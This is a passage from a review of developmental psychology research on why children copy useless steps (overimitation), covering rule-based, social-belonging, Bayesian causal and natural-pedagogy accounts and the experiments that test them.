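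Keupp and her colleagues use football as an example. Players want the ball behind the goal line, and it would often be easier to throw it there. Nobody thinks a striker is irrational for kicking it, because a ball thrown into the net does not count as a goal. The researchers suggest that "overimitation" is the wrong word for such cases, since a step the activity requires is not superfluous.

Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *Over-imitation is not automatic*, add that a child can see A-B-E both as an activity that includes getting E and as a roundabout way of getting E. She acts on whichever description fits what she thinks the task is. The rule account therefore doesn't require her to misunderstand how the jar works, and it predicts that she will tap on some occasions and not on others.

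Children's answers about useless steps give the account some support. In a 2011 study by Kenward, Karlsson and Persson, five-year-olds mostly could not say why they would perform the useless step, and the researchers concluded that the children had learned a norm. Someone who had learned a custom without the reason for it would answer this way, much as many adults would struggle to explain why people clink glasses. But a child who copies because she likes the adult might also be unable to explain why.

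Copying looks the same whatever the reason for it, so researchers began studying how children react when someone else leaves out the useless step.

### A puppet that skips a step

In *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative and enforce their performance*, Kenward (2012) had children and a puppet watch an adult perform a routine that included a useless step. When the puppet took its turn and skipped that step, the children often protested, even if it had got the reward. Children who merely thought the step was necessary for getting the reward would have had no reason to protest once the puppet succeeded. Kenward concluded that children tend to treat whatever adults do as something one ought to do.

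Whiten and his colleagues object in *Social Learning in the Real-World* that the experiment gave children many hints to copy the adult. In the warm-up, the experimenter encouraged children to watch and copy an adult, and to help correct the puppet when it went wrong. The adult then told the child and the puppet to watch the demonstration. Children could have concluded that everybody copies the adult in this game, without having any view about how people ought to open boxes.

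Keupp and colleagues went further and varied what the activity appeared to be. They tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds with three games. In one, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. For some children, she first showed that the apparatus could ring the bell, then said she would show them something else, which she called "daxing", and performed the whole routine. For the others, she skipped this first demonstration and said she was going to ring the bells.

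The child then had a turn while the adult looked away and pretended to write. Next, the puppet played twice, once with the clock hand and once without, and rang the bell both times. The adult looked away again and asked the child after each turn whether the puppet had done it correctly. Finally, the child had another turn.

Every child copied a useless step in at least one of the games on the first turn, whatever the adult had called the activity. Children protested clearly in 29 per cent of the turns in which the puppet left out the useless step, and hardly ever when it included the step. About half the children protested at least once. In 84 per cent of the clear protests, children used the language of obligation, such as telling the puppet that it must do things a certain way. Children protested more when the adult had called the activity "daxing" than when the adult had called it "ringing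 the bells".

The difference also held for protests made after the bell had rung. A child who objects earlier may be warning the puppet that its method will fail, but she has no reason to give that warning once the bell has rung. The five-year-olds' answers to the adult's question agreed with their protests. They called the full routine correct and the shortcut wrong more often than they would have by guessing, especially after "daxing". The three-year-olds mostly called both correct, perhaps because children that age tend to say yes.

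The experimenters had the puppet make mistakes on purpose in the warm-up games to encourage children to intervene. This may explain why the children spoke up so readily, but not why they objected almost only to the missing step. The half who never protested are harder to interpret. Some may have been shy, and others may have copied the step without thinking that anyone else had to. Keupp and colleagues compare the second case to imitating a footballer's dance after scoring, which is worth copying but optional for other players.

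The protests may also depend on the meaning of a word. If a man announces that he is going to waltz and then walks across the room, we might object without thinking that he ought to waltz. Similarly, a child may correct the puppet because turning the clock hand is part of what "daxing" means. That definition is still a rule, but a weaker one than a belief that people ought to turn the clock hand whenever they ring the bells. Children who protested when the task was called "ringing the bells" cannot have been correcting the word, because the puppet had rung them. Keupp and colleagues suspect that young children are quick to see rules where there are none.

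They also emphasise that children kept copying the useless step after seeing the puppet succeed without it, which is hard to explain if the children were confused about the mechanism. However, copying fell significantly between the first turn and the second. For a minority, the puppet may have corrected a mistaken belief or shown that skipping the step was allowed.

### Daxing or finishing the puzzle

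In the 2013 study, the name of the activity changed how much children protested but not how much they copied, possibly because nearly all of them copied whatever it was called. To avoid this in the 2015 study, Keupp and colleagues first showed 32 children, aged about three and a half to five and a half, that the experimenter sometimes did "extra and silly" things.

In one task, the experimenter put two loose pieces into a puzzle and left the remaining pieces under transparent cups. She demonstrated an activity with a made-up name, in which she performed a useless step, pulled off a Velcro strip, turned over a cup and added the piece under it to the puzzle. She then asked the child either to do the named activity or to help finish the puzzle. Each child did two tasks with each kind of request.

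Children performed the useless step less often when asked to produce the result. In a second study, children also criticised a puppet less for leaving out the step when the puppet's task was to produce the result.

The children had seen the experimenter turn over a cup only as part of the named activity, so they had no demonstration of the short method to copy. To finish the puzzle without the useless step, a child had to pick the useful steps out of the longer routine herself. The theory of automatic causal encoding holds that children store every deliberate act as necessary, but a child who had done that could not have left the useless step out.

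A wish to please could still explain how children respond to the different requests, though. An adult who asks for a finished puzzle has told the child what would please her, and a child who wants her approval might finish it for that reason.

In a 2016 study, Keupp and four colleagues tested whether children would copy a useless step when it destroyed a valuable item belonging to someone else. Children copied the step less when it caused this harm, and criticised others less for leaving it out. But they still copied the harmful step more when the experimenter had presented the routine as a convention than when she had presented it as a way to get a result. They seem to have treated the convention as one reason among several in deciding what to do.

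### The ritual stance

Psychologists who study rituals similarly distinguish two attitudes to an action. A child who takes an instrumental stance asks what each step brings about, while one who takes a ritual stance assumes that people do it this way because it is the custom, and doesn't expect a physical reason. The second child can't easily tell which details matter, so it makes sense to copy them all.

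An adult's words can encourage either stance. Herrmann and three colleagues reported in 2013 that preschoolers copied a routine more faithfully when the experimenter described it as a convention rather than as a way to achieve something. According to Keupp and colleagues, the children who copied more faithfully also gave more conventional explanations of what they had done. *Understanding overimitation in social interaction* (Rizvanović, 2025) cites similar findings by Watson-Jones and colleagues (2014) and Clegg and Legare (2016).

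These experiments show that children respond to the wording, but calling an action a convention comes close to telling them to copy it. Children don't seem to need such a strong hint. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello found in 2011 that young children treated new actions as norms even when nobody taught them the action or used words such as "must" and "should".

Two people doing the same odd thing at once can also suggest a convention, because a child has reason to think they learned the movement somewhere. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes an experiment in which three- to six-year-olds copied more faithfully after watching two people act at the same time than after watching one person act twice or two people act one after the other.

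In the joint-action study, Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz expected something similar when two adults worked together on one box. They tested 101 children aged three to six. Either one adult opened the box alone or two opened it together, each working on one side. The useless step was to touch the top of the box's front with a T-shaped stick, held with either one hand or two. In the joint version, the two-handed hold used one hand from each adult.

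After watching one adult, 58 per cent of the children copied the step, compared with 49 per cent after watching two. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The estimate is imprecise, and the results are compatible with a joint demonstration raising the odds of copying by about half or cutting them to about a third. Whether the adults used one hand or two made almost no difference.

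Several details could have hidden an effect. The adults avoided looking at each other, and only one of them took out the prize, so children may have thought one was only helping the other. Children who had seen the joint demonstration worked with an adult who waited for them to start the useless step, and they may have mistaken her waiting for reluctance. The box was also opaque, so children could not see that the stick did nothing inside it.

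Still, cooperation might not suggest a ritual. When two people open a box together, they are dividing up a job, and children can judge each step by whether it helps get the prize. People who perform the same pointless movement in parallel, by contrast, have no practical reason to match each other. Rizvanović found in another experiment that adults apparently do expect people to copy joint actions more faithfully, but young children may not share that expectation.

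There is no such practical standard for a useless step that comes after the goal is reached. Children often copied such a step in the 2015 study by Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins. A child can easily treat it as part of a longer routine, like saying grace after a meal, since a rule can require a step at the end as well as at the beginning. But she could just as easily copy it because she likes the adult.

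An action that looks like a ritual to an observer may be a practical means to the person performing it. Hoehl and colleagues give the example of cargo cults, religious movements in coastal New Guinea and island Melanesia. Their members built wooden planes and radio stations and drilled with wooden bayonets. These actions could not work physically, but the members hoped to persuade their ancestors to send them the goods they had seen Europeans receive.

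Keupp and colleagues consider whether children might likewise believe that a useless step has some invisible effect. They think this is unlikely in their own games, which had little in common with rituals meant to reach gods or bring good health. They also know of no evidence that children hold magical beliefs about such games.

### Copying as a means to a social end

Over and Carpenter argued in 2012 that what children copy depends on what they want at the time. A child who mainly wants to learn how a box works may leave out steps that don't help to open it, while one who mainly wants to get along with the adult may copy everything. On this account, the useless step is a means to a social end. A child who copies a man tapping a jar knows that tapping doesn't open it and doesn't consider it part of opening the jar, but taps to be more like him.

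Copying a useless step is better evidence that a child wants to be like the adult than copying a useful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child who wants to be like the adult copies his useless tap 90 per cent of the time, while one who only wants what is in the jar copies it 5 per cent of the time. Seeing a child tap then multiplies the odds that she wants to be like him by 18. Seeing her take off the lid leaves those odds unchanged, because both kinds of child would do that.

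Bas and Mascaro explain in a similar way why their 15-month-olds expected a character to side with the one whose pointless detour it had repeated. Inefficient actions attract attention, and someone who repeats one probably does so on purpose. Repeating it also takes effort, which suggests that the follower values doing what the other person does. They also cite an experiment in which 16-month-olds watched people light a lamp. The infants expected people to be on better terms if they had all used their foreheads than if they had lit it in different ways.

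Infants also draw conclusions from imitation that has no practical goal. In *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions* (Kudrnova, Spelke and Thomas, 2024), one puppet repeated an adult's nonsense sounds while another replied with different ones. When the adult showed distress, 22 of 32 infants looked first at the puppet that had imitated her. In another version, the adult imitated one of the puppets, and 26 of 33 infants looked first at that puppet when the adult became upset.

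In a further experiment, infants did not expect the imitator to respond to the distress of somebody new. They therefore seem to have inferred a relationship between two individuals, not that the imitator was kind to everyone. If children expect imitators to be close to the people they imitate, they may have a reason to imitate those they want to be close to. But these infants only watched, so the experiments do not show that children act on that reason.

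Nielsen and Blank (2011) provide more direct evidence. Children aged four and five saw one adult open a box with useless steps and another open it without them. One of the adults then left. Children tended to copy the useless steps when the adult who used them stayed, and to leave them out when the efficient adult stayed. In both cases, they had seen that the box could be opened without the useless steps.

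Keupp and colleagues interpret this as children adjusting to context, although it looks like clear evidence for the belonging account. The adult who stays may show children which activity is going on. For example, a boy who says grace at his grandmother's table but not at home may think the rule applies only there, or he may do it because he loves her, and his behaviour would look the same in either case.

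Experiments on exclusion try to change how much children want to belong. *I wanna be like you*, by Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025), reviews several. In a 2016 study, five- and six-year-olds imitated more accurately after being rejected by members of their own group than after being included. A 2025 study found a similar pattern in younger preschoolers. Older preschoolers, however, copied more useless steps after being included in a ball game than after being left out.

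The belonging account's predictions are unclear if both rejection and inclusion can increase copying. A rejected child may copy to get back into the group, while an included child may copy because she likes its members. Rejection could also make a child pay more attention to the group's rules, since she has more to lose by breaking them. Some of these studies also measure more than overimitation. Hoehl and colleagues note that the imitation score in a 2009 study by Over and Carpenter combined one useless step with the choice of tool and several useful actions.

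Studies of whom children copy give only modest support to the idea that children copy useless steps to belong. Gruber and colleagues found that preschoolers were more likely to copy useless steps from someone on their own team, but the researchers concluded that team membership affected children's social identification more than their copying. The demonstrator's presence had a larger effect in the experiment by Marsh and colleagues, where children tapped the duck box much more often after a live demonstration than after a video. This may be because children can befriend a live adult, but a live adult may also hold their attention better.

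### Does copying go with a preference for one's own kind?

Most of these experiments change something about the demonstrator. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois instead asked whether toddlers who prefer members of their own group also copy more useless steps. They tested 73 toddlers aged 16 to 21 months. An adult opened three boxes, each time performing one useless action and two useful ones. In a separate task, a woman and a robot on a screen appeared to offer the toddler identical soft toys.

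About 41 per cent of the toddlers copied at least one useless action, so overimitation begins to appear at this age, though they usually left the useless action out. How much they copied was unrelated to whether they chose the woman's toy or the robot's.

This is weak evidence against the belonging account, mainly because the toy task failed to detect the preference it was meant to measure. The 58 toddlers who completed it took the woman's toy 51 per cent of the time, as expected if they chose at random. On average, they made a choice on only about two of the four trials. If a task mostly records random choices, its scores will not be related to anything else.

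Even a good measure of group preference might have missed the motive, because a toddler can want to be like the particular woman who showed her the box without preferring humans to robots in general. The same two researchers had earlier found no link between preschoolers' overimitation and parents' questionnaire answers about their children's social tendencies. The questionnaire may also have missed the motive, since a sociable child may not care much about the experimenter.

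### Strangers at the zoo

If people copy useless steps as a means to a social end, they should skip them when nobody is there to appreciate them. *Social Learning in the Real-World* comes close to testing this with a study at a zoo. A woman pretending to be a visitor used a stick to remove some bolts from a transparent box, poked the stick into a useless hole, then opened a door and took out a note. She laughed at the note, put everything back and moved out of sight. Real visitors who had been standing nearby then had the box to themselves.

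Of the 100 people who had seen the woman and got the note out, 84 performed all or part of her useless routine, compared with 18 of the 121 who had not seen her. Adults copied about as much as children. Of the 84 who removed the bolts, 78 used the same method as the woman, whether she had dragged them out from the front or pushed them from behind.

The groups were not entirely random. The experimenters counted visitors who started on the box before the woman could demonstrate as part of the comparison group, and these people may have been more inclined to work things out for themselves. But this seems very unlikely to explain a difference between 84 and 15 per cent.

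Whiten and his colleagues argue that the zoo visitors had no social reason to copy. The demonstrator was a stranger who had not spoken to them and had left before their turn. This counts strongly against any version of the belonging account in which people copy to please a demonstrator who is present. Its defenders could instead say that copying becomes a habit because it usually helps us get along with others. That would explain the zoo result, but the account would no longer predict that copying stops when the demonstrator leaves.

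Whiten and his colleagues also reject the rule account for this setting. The visitors saw one person open the box once, so they had no evidence that her method was common, and nothing in the demonstration suggested that it was the correct one. The researchers conclude that visitors copied the woman because they assumed her actions contained useful information about how to get the note.

This argument is less convincing than their case against belonging. Experiments by Schmidt and colleagues suggest that children can infer a norm from a single action. Visitors to a zoo exhibit may also think there is a proper way to use it, because somebody evidently designed it and put out a stick. A visitor might remove the bolts for the same reason she would follow numbered arrows in a museum. The experimenters asked people whether they had realised they were being watched, but not why they had removed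 the bolts or whether the next visitor ought to do the same. Those answers could have shown whether people were following a rule or just being cautious.

### Telling a rule from a wish to belong

In both accounts, children may copy a step they know is useless. The accounts differ on what the step is for, so they lead to different predictions about how copying changes with the people present, the task and the person acting.

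| Observation | If the child is following a rule | If the child is copying to belong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else skips the step and still succeeds | She objects | She has little reason to object |
| She acts alone and expects nobody to find out | She keeps the step if the rule still applies | She drops it |
| The same adult asks for the result instead of the named activity | She drops the step | She keeps it, unless she thinks the adult would prefer the shortcut |
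| She already has another way to make friends with the adult | It makes no difference | She copies less |

Protest is the best evidence so far. Keupp and colleagues point out that the belonging account could explain it only by adding that children think everyone else should try to be like the adult too. There is no reason within the account to add this. However, a child might also correct the puppet to show loyalty to the adult. In the 2013 study, the adult had turned away but was still in the room and could presumably hear the child. The evidence would be more convincing if children still objected to the shortcut after the adult had left.

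Whether children still perform a useless step when they are alone only partly shows why they copy it. If they keep performing it, as the five-year-olds in Schleihauf and colleagues' experiment did, they are probably not doing it just to please someone in the room, but they could be following a rule or copying out of caution. If they stop, they might have copied it because they wanted company, or they might think the rule applies only when people are playing together.

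An experiment could separate the accounts better by varying who is present and what the child is asked to do independently. Each child would first see one adult open a box with a useless step, calling it "daxing", and another open it without the step. An experimenter would then ask the child either to dax or to get the toy, with the first adult, the second or neither present. If she is following a rule about daxing, she should perform the step when asked to dax and skip it when asked to get the toy, whoever is there. If she is copying to belong, her behaviour should depend on which adult is present, even when the request is the same. With both adults out of earshot, a puppet could then say it will dax and skip the step. A child who corrects the puppet is probably defending a rule, since she has no adult to impress.

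## How repeated demonstrations and teaching change what is copied

In most puzzle-box experiments, children saw one routine that never varied. A child who watches her father open jars all week has better evidence of which steps matter. If he twists the lid every time but wipes his hands only on some days, and every jar opens, the wiping can't be necessary. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in *Children’s imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence* and tested whether preschoolers copy as it predicts. They also tested how copying changes when a child thinks the adult is teaching her, since a teacher presumably has a reason for each step.

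### Which steps could be causes

Suppose an adult performs three actions, A, B and C, on a toy, which then plays music. In the model, the cause is either the whole sequence or one of its endings, so the candidates are ABC, BC and C. If the adult then performs DBC and the music plays again, DBC becomes another candidate.

Each hypothesis in the model is a set of sequences, each of which always produces the music, and nothing outside the set produces it. The four candidate sequences, ABC, DBC, BC and C, can form 16 sets. A set explains both successes if it contains BC or C, because both demonstrations ended that way, or if it contains both ABC and DBC. Twelve sets contain BC or C, and one more contains only ABC and DBC, so 13 remain.

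To make the music herself, the child picks one of these sets, favouring the more probable ones, and then picks a cause from it at random. A set with two causes gives half its probability to each. If all 13 sets are equally probable, the shares for ABC add up to 2.75 out of 13, or 0.21, and DBC gets the same. BC and C each get 3.75 out of 13, or 0.29 (the paper prints 0.28). The child is therefore more likely to choose BC or C than ABC or DBC, even though the adult never performed either ending alone.

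Suppose that DBC produced no music. That sequence included DBC, BC and C, so none of them can be a cause, which leaves ABC with a probability of 1. Further successes with ABC would not have narrowed the possibilities, because every set that explains the first success also explains the rest. By the same reasoning, children who watched an identical puzzle-box routine three times learned no more about which steps mattered than they could have learned from the first.

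### What the child expects beforehand

Children probably don't start out thinking that all sets of causes are equally likely. The model gives each candidate a starting chance of being a cause:

P(cause) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × exp(−β × (n − 2)))

Here n is the number of actions in the sequence, and p is the chance that a two-action sequence is a cause, so a low p means the child expects few things to work. When β is above zero, longer sequences have a higher chance of being causes. Buchsbaum and colleagues justify this with the principle of rational action. If adults seldom do anything pointless, most of what they do before the music starts probably matters. The model calculates the starting probability of a whole set by multiplying the chances that the candidates in it are causes by the chances that the other candidates are not.

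The values that best matched children's behaviour were p = 0.1 and β = 1.4. With these values, a single action has a 3 per cent chance of being a cause, a pair 10 per cent and a triplet 31 per cent. When ABC and DBC both succeed, the child should choose BC with a probability of 0.34, ABC and DBC with 0.28 each, and C with 0.09. BC comes first because it is the longest sequence that both demonstrations share. Its lead is small because expecting few causes favours BC, which explains both successes by itself, but expecting adults to waste no effort suggests that A and D did something too.

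### The musical toys

The first experiment tested 81 children, mostly aged three to five. An experimenter showed each child a rubbery ball or a stuffed toy with rings and tabs, and said she knew it played music but not how to make it work. She then tried five three-action sequences, such as knocking, stretching and rolling, performing each one twice. She acted pleased when the music played and disappointed when it did not. A hidden remote control produced the music, so children could not tell from the toy which actions mattered.

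There were 27 children in each condition. The table shows what they did when the experimenter handed them the toy.

| Condition | What the child saw | Three steps | BC only | C only | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ABC" | ABC worked each time; other sequences ending in C failed | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| "BC" | Three different sequences ending in BC worked; others ending in C failed | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
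| "C" | All five sequences, each ending in C, worked | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

Seven children in the "BC" condition left out the first action and performed only BC, a sequence they had never seen by itself. This should not have happened if children automatically encoded every deliberate action as necessary. The children are unlikely to have just forgotten how the sequences began, because no child produced BC alone in the "C" condition, where the experimenter performed exactly the same actions. The only difference was that in the "C" condition the two sequences without BC also worked.

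The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93. With the best-fitting values, the model predicts a split of 78 to 22 per cent between three steps and BC in the "ABC" condition, where the children who did one or the other split 20 to 1. In the "BC" condition, the predicted split is 51 to 49 per cent, and the children split 10 to 7. In both conditions, the children chose the longer sequence a little more often than the model predicts.

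Buchsbaum and colleagues describe copying all three steps as a kind of overimitation. It doesn't meet the stricter definition used here, because children couldn't see that the first action did nothing and could only work that out by comparing demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that preschoolers can use such comparisons to drop a doubtful step, but it doesn't explain why they copy a tap on a transparent box.

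### When the adult knows the answer

An adult who is experimenting might try anything, so her choice of actions says nothing about how the toy works. A teacher chooses actions because of how it works. The model allows for this by adding a term to Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | action, effect) ∝ P(effect | hypothesis, action) × P(action | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The middle term is the probability that the adult would choose this action if the hypothesis were true. If the adult acts at random, this probability is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels out. For a teacher, it is proportional to how strongly the action would make the learner believe that hypothesis.

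A simplified example with invented numbers shows the term's effect. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that all three actions are necessary or that BC is enough, and then sees an adult produce music with ABC. If the adult was experimenting, the child's belief that all three are necessary stays at 0.5, because ABC works either way. Now suppose the adult is a teacher who shows only sequences that work. If all three actions are necessary, she has to show ABC. If BC is enough, she could show ABC, which would leave the child's belief at 0.5, or BC, which would make the child certain that BC is enough. Under the term, she chooses ABC and BC in the ratio 0.5 to 1, so she shows ABC one time in three. Seeing ABC therefore raises the child's belief that all three actions are necessary to 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. If the teacher takes this reasoning into account and the child takes into account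 that she does, the belief rises to 0.83, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.

In the second experiment, 27 other children saw the demonstrations from the "BC" condition. This time the experimenter said she would show them how the toy worked, including some things that made it play music and some that did not. She also acted as if she had expected each result. Fourteen children copied three steps, 13 did something else, and none performed BC alone.

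The number who copied three steps rose only from 10 to 14, which could easily be chance. The number who performed BC alone fell from seven to none, which is harder to attribute to chance (p is about 0.01), although the comparison group came from the first experiment and the researchers did not assign children to the two experiments at random. Teaching seems to have discouraged children from taking the shortcut, but some who might otherwise have taken it apparently did something new instead of copying faithfully.

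Without any new adjustment, the model's predictions correlated with the results at 0.99. This is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison covers only two kinds of sequence in two conditions, and the researchers had already used the children's responses in one of those conditions to choose p and β. The comparison also leaves out the children who did something else, nearly half of those the experimenter taught. Each child gave only one response, so the results can't show whether each child weighs several possibilities or whether different children settle on different ones.

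The inference also depends on what else the child thinks the teacher could have shown. This teacher had promised to demonstrate failures too, so if all three actions were necessary, she could have shown this by performing BC and letting it fail. Adding this option to the simplified example returns the child's belief to 0.5, because each kind of teacher now has an equally good alternative to ABC. Children who copied all three steps may have expected the teacher to do only what was needed, without considering what she had left out.

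Children do sometimes seem to draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) applied the same kind of model to exploration. If a teacher demonstrates one function of a toy and stops, a child can infer that the toy has no others, since a helpful teacher would have shown them. Bonawitz and colleagues found that teaching made children less likely to try irrelevant actions, but also less likely to discover anything new.

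Buchsbaum and colleagues' model represents only beliefs about what causes what. It cannot represent a child who knows that BC is enough but thinks one ought to do A first, and it does not penalize extra effort. Teaching could encourage a rule that A comes first as well as the causal belief. A fixed rule is less plausible in this experiment, though, because the first action varied among the sequences that worked. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that a repeated sequence with no obvious physical result might lead children to suspect a social purpose, such as manners or ritual, but they did not test this.

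### Natural pedagogy

Buchsbaum and colleagues hold that a demonstration is informative because of what the teacher knows and wants the child to learn. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, who had proposed the principle of rational action, put more weight on the signals that accompany a demonstration. In *Natural pedagogy* (2009), they propose that humans evolved a way to pass on general knowledge by communicating it. Normally, a learner has to see several cases before she can generalise, but if someone shows her how to open a milk carton, she learns at once how to open cartons of that kind. They suspect that this ability became valuable when our ancestors started making tools in ways whose purpose an onlooker could not see.

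According to the theory, infants notice signals that somebody is addressing them, expect those signals to refer to something, and expect to learn something that applies beyond the present occasion. Newborns, for example, look longer at a face looking at them than at one looking away, and six-month-olds follow an adult's gaze to an object if she has first made eye contact or spoken to them in the voice adults use with babies.

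Evidence for the third tendency is the most relevant to imitation. When someone shows an 18-month-old infant that she likes an object, he expects other people to like it too if she was addressing him, but otherwise treats it as her own taste. Similarly, an infant who watches a woman light a lamp with her head might take the action as information about lamps if she is speaking to him, and otherwise as information about her. Communicative cues would then help him tell a convention from a personal preference after a single demonstration.

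Some of this evidence is open to question. *The cultural evolution of teaching*, following a critique by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, disputes that infants are born with a special readiness to be taught, noting that they do not consistently prefer direct eye contact to an averted gaze. Communicative cues may also help for simpler reasons. *The development of social learning* reviews studies in which infants imitated more after an adult had called their name or caught their attention, but also cites a finding that such signals can help 18-month-olds divide a stream of movement into separate actions. An infant who hears her name just before the important step may copy it because she noticed where it began, without thinking that anyone was teaching her.

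### The lamp from across the room

Király and colleagues tested natural pedagogy with 69 infants of 14 months by repeating the lamp experiment with and without communication. In the communicative version, each infant sat on a parent's lap about a metre from the table, and the woman called the infant by name and made eye contact between head touches. In the other version, the infant was playing with a parent on the floor about two metres away when the woman walked in and lit the lamp without looking at or speaking to the infant. She sounded a buzzer to attract the infant's attention, and a helper behind a one-way mirror used a hidden light to tell her when the infant was watching.

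Infants were selective only when the woman addressed them. In that case, 11 of 17 copied her when her hands had been free, and 4 of 17 when they had been occupied. Without communication, 5 of 17 copied her when her hands had been free, and 8 of 18 when they had been occupied. Király and colleagues conclude that infants learn such an arbitrary way of using an object only when somebody communicates it to them.

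Communication seems to have affected how selective the infants were more than how often they copied. Across both kinds of demonstration, 44 per cent copied when the woman addressed them and 37 per cent when she did not. When her hands were free, 11 of 17 infants copied if she addressed them and 5 of 17 if she did not, but this difference is not quite reliable by itself (p is about 0.08). Infants practically never touch a lamp with their heads unless they have seen someone do it, so the 13 who copied without communication must have learned the action just by watching.

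In their review, Hoehl and colleagues object that the infants' distance from the woman also differed. This matters because infants can be selective only if they notice what her hands are doing. At two metres, an infant on the floor may have seen her head go down without seeing whether she was holding the blanket closed. Király and colleagues found that infants in all conditions looked at her for similar lengths of time, but this does not show they noticed her hands.

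The groups also differed in who was present at the test. The woman who had addressed the infants stayed while they played with the lamp, whereas the other infants received it from a different adult, who then left. To check whether this mattered, Király and colleagues gave another group a communicative demonstration, with the woman's hands free, and tested them a week later. Nine of 13 infants (69 per cent) copied the head touch when the woman was present, and 9 of 18 (50 per cent) did when only a parent was there. The infants who copied in her absence can't have been doing it for her benefit at that moment. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is large enough that her presence may have helped.

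Király and colleagues also found that only about two-thirds of the infants who tried to light the lamp with their heads succeeded, whereas using a hand always worked. This makes it less likely that infants kept using their heads because they had found it more effective.

### Strangers who ignored the child

If children copy useless steps because they think an adult is teaching them, they should copy less from someone who takes no notice of them. Hoehl, Zettersten and colleagues (2014), in *The role of social interaction and pedagogical cues*, tested this with 99 five-year-olds. The children had to get a golden marble out of a transparent box and exchange it for stickers. The long routine began with four useless steps: clapping, pushing a lever, tapping a magnetic rod on the palm and pressing a button with it. The useful step was to lift a flap and pull the marble out with the rod.

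Each of 84 children watched one adult perform the long routine, had a turn alone with the box, and then watched another adult use only the useful step. Some of these adults had played a warm-up game with the child and spoke to her during the demonstration. Others were strangers who walked in, announced they wanted stickers, took a marble and left without addressing the child. The remaining 15 children saw no demonstration and performed an average of 0.40 useless steps.

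| Adult who showed the long routine | Adult who showed the shortcut | Useless steps after the long routine (of 4) | Useless steps after the shortcut (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and communicative | Familiar and communicative | 1.89 | 0.54 |
| Familiar and communicative | Stranger | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| Stranger | Familiar and communicative | 1.61 | 0.96 |

Children copied the stranger's useless steps about as often as the familiar adult's. The researchers had expected a difference but did not find one, which is a serious problem for the idea that overimitation at this age depends on communicative cues. The researchers suggest that infants need an adult to point out what is important, while five-year-olds can remember a whole routine without help. The strangers also acted without hesitation, so they may have seemed to know how the box worked even though they weren't teaching anyone.

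Other experiments also suggest that older children will copy useless steps even when the adult isn't addressing them. Hoehl and colleagues' review describes a study in which four-year-olds copied useless steps that one adult was teaching to another. Marsh and colleagues studied five- to eight-year-olds and found that the older children copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact, the opposite of what we would expect if children copied simply because they were being taught.

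The review also mentions a 2012 study that seems to conflict with the musical-toy findings. Wood, Kendal and Flynn showed five-year-olds videos in which a demonstrator claimed either to know how to do the task or not to know. The claim made little difference to copying, though children did copy adults more than they copied other children. One likely reason for the conflict is that this apparatus was transparent, whereas children couldn't tell how the musical toys worked. When a child can see that a step does nothing, she has less need to rely on an expert's knowledge of the mechanism, and any reason she still has for copying is probably social. The demonstrator with the musical toys also tried things and failed, which may have been more convincing than just saying they didn't know.

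Communication made more difference when an adult showed children the shortcut. Among children who had learned the long routine from a familiar adult, useless steps fell by an average of 1.35 if another familiar adult demonstrated the shortcut, but by only 0.28 if a stranger did. This is hard to explain if children copied because they misunderstood the box, since the stranger's success should have corrected the mistake just as well. The 0.28 fall may still be real, because the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a small effect. Children who had learned the long routine from a stranger averaged 0.96 useless steps after a familiar adult showed them the shortcut, which was not reliably more than the 0.40 among children who had seen no demonstration. But the group that saw no demonstration was small, so the familiar adult may not have eliminated copying.

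The label "communicative" also covers several differences in this experiment. The familiar adult had played with the child, and the stranger had not. The stranger took the stickers and the familiar adult never did, which may have made the stranger's shortcut look like a quick way to get a prize and the familiar adult's actions look like a lesson. After the stranger had shown the shortcut and left, the familiar adult, who had taught the long routine, told the child it was the child's turn. She said the child could get the marble in any way and then left the room, but her invitation may still have reminded the child that the game was hers.

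A later experiment suggests that a friendly demonstration of the shortcut does not always stop children from copying useless steps. Schleihauf (2018), in *Why do we imitate nonsense?*, used the same procedure but first put children and adults into teams with coloured shirts. The children kept performing the useless steps after the second adult had shown them the shortcut, even when that adult was on their team. Schleihauf suspects that drawing shirts and celebrating the teams made the session feel like a game in which saving effort was not the goal.

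Schleihauf and Hoehl varied how kind the adult demonstrators were. At first, children copied useless steps from kind and unkind adults equally. Once they had seen both adults' methods, they tended to prefer the kind adult's. Five-year-olds may therefore copy the first method they see from almost anyone, and consider whom to follow only when they know there is a choice.

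## Differences between ages, cultures and species

Researchers have compared ages, cultures and species partly to test explanations of why children copy useless steps. If children copy them only because they misunderstand how the box works, the copying should fade as they learn about objects. If they copy them because humans everywhere care about customs, the copying should appear in every society and perhaps in no other animal. The results are hard to interpret because a learner can leave out a step for several reasons, including forgetting it.

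### From infancy to adulthood

Gellén and Buttelmann had shown that individual infants adjust their copying to a demonstrator's constraints, and they later tested older children too. The selectivity they found at 14 months had disappeared by the third year, when children copied the unusual action whether or not the demonstrator was constrained. Two-year-olds presumably still know that they could use their hands, so on the efficiency account they must have gained another reason to copy, such as wanting to do things the adult's way.

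But the rival accounts can also explain this change. A two-year-old can bend over a lamp without propping herself up on her hands, so motor resonance should no longer depend on where the demonstrator's hands are. She may also be less easily distracted by a blanket. The loss of selectivity is therefore weak evidence about why infants were selective.

Children also copy useless steps more over the same years and beyond. Part of the increase may come from memory, since a useless step makes a routine longer and a young child may not be able to remember all of it. Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing imitation*, tested this with a four-step routine for opening a box. The early steps unlocked the box in one version and did nothing in the other, where the box was never locked. Children aged two to five watched one of the two routines on video. Those over three and a half copied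 more than the younger ones in both versions, so the increase was not limited to useless steps.

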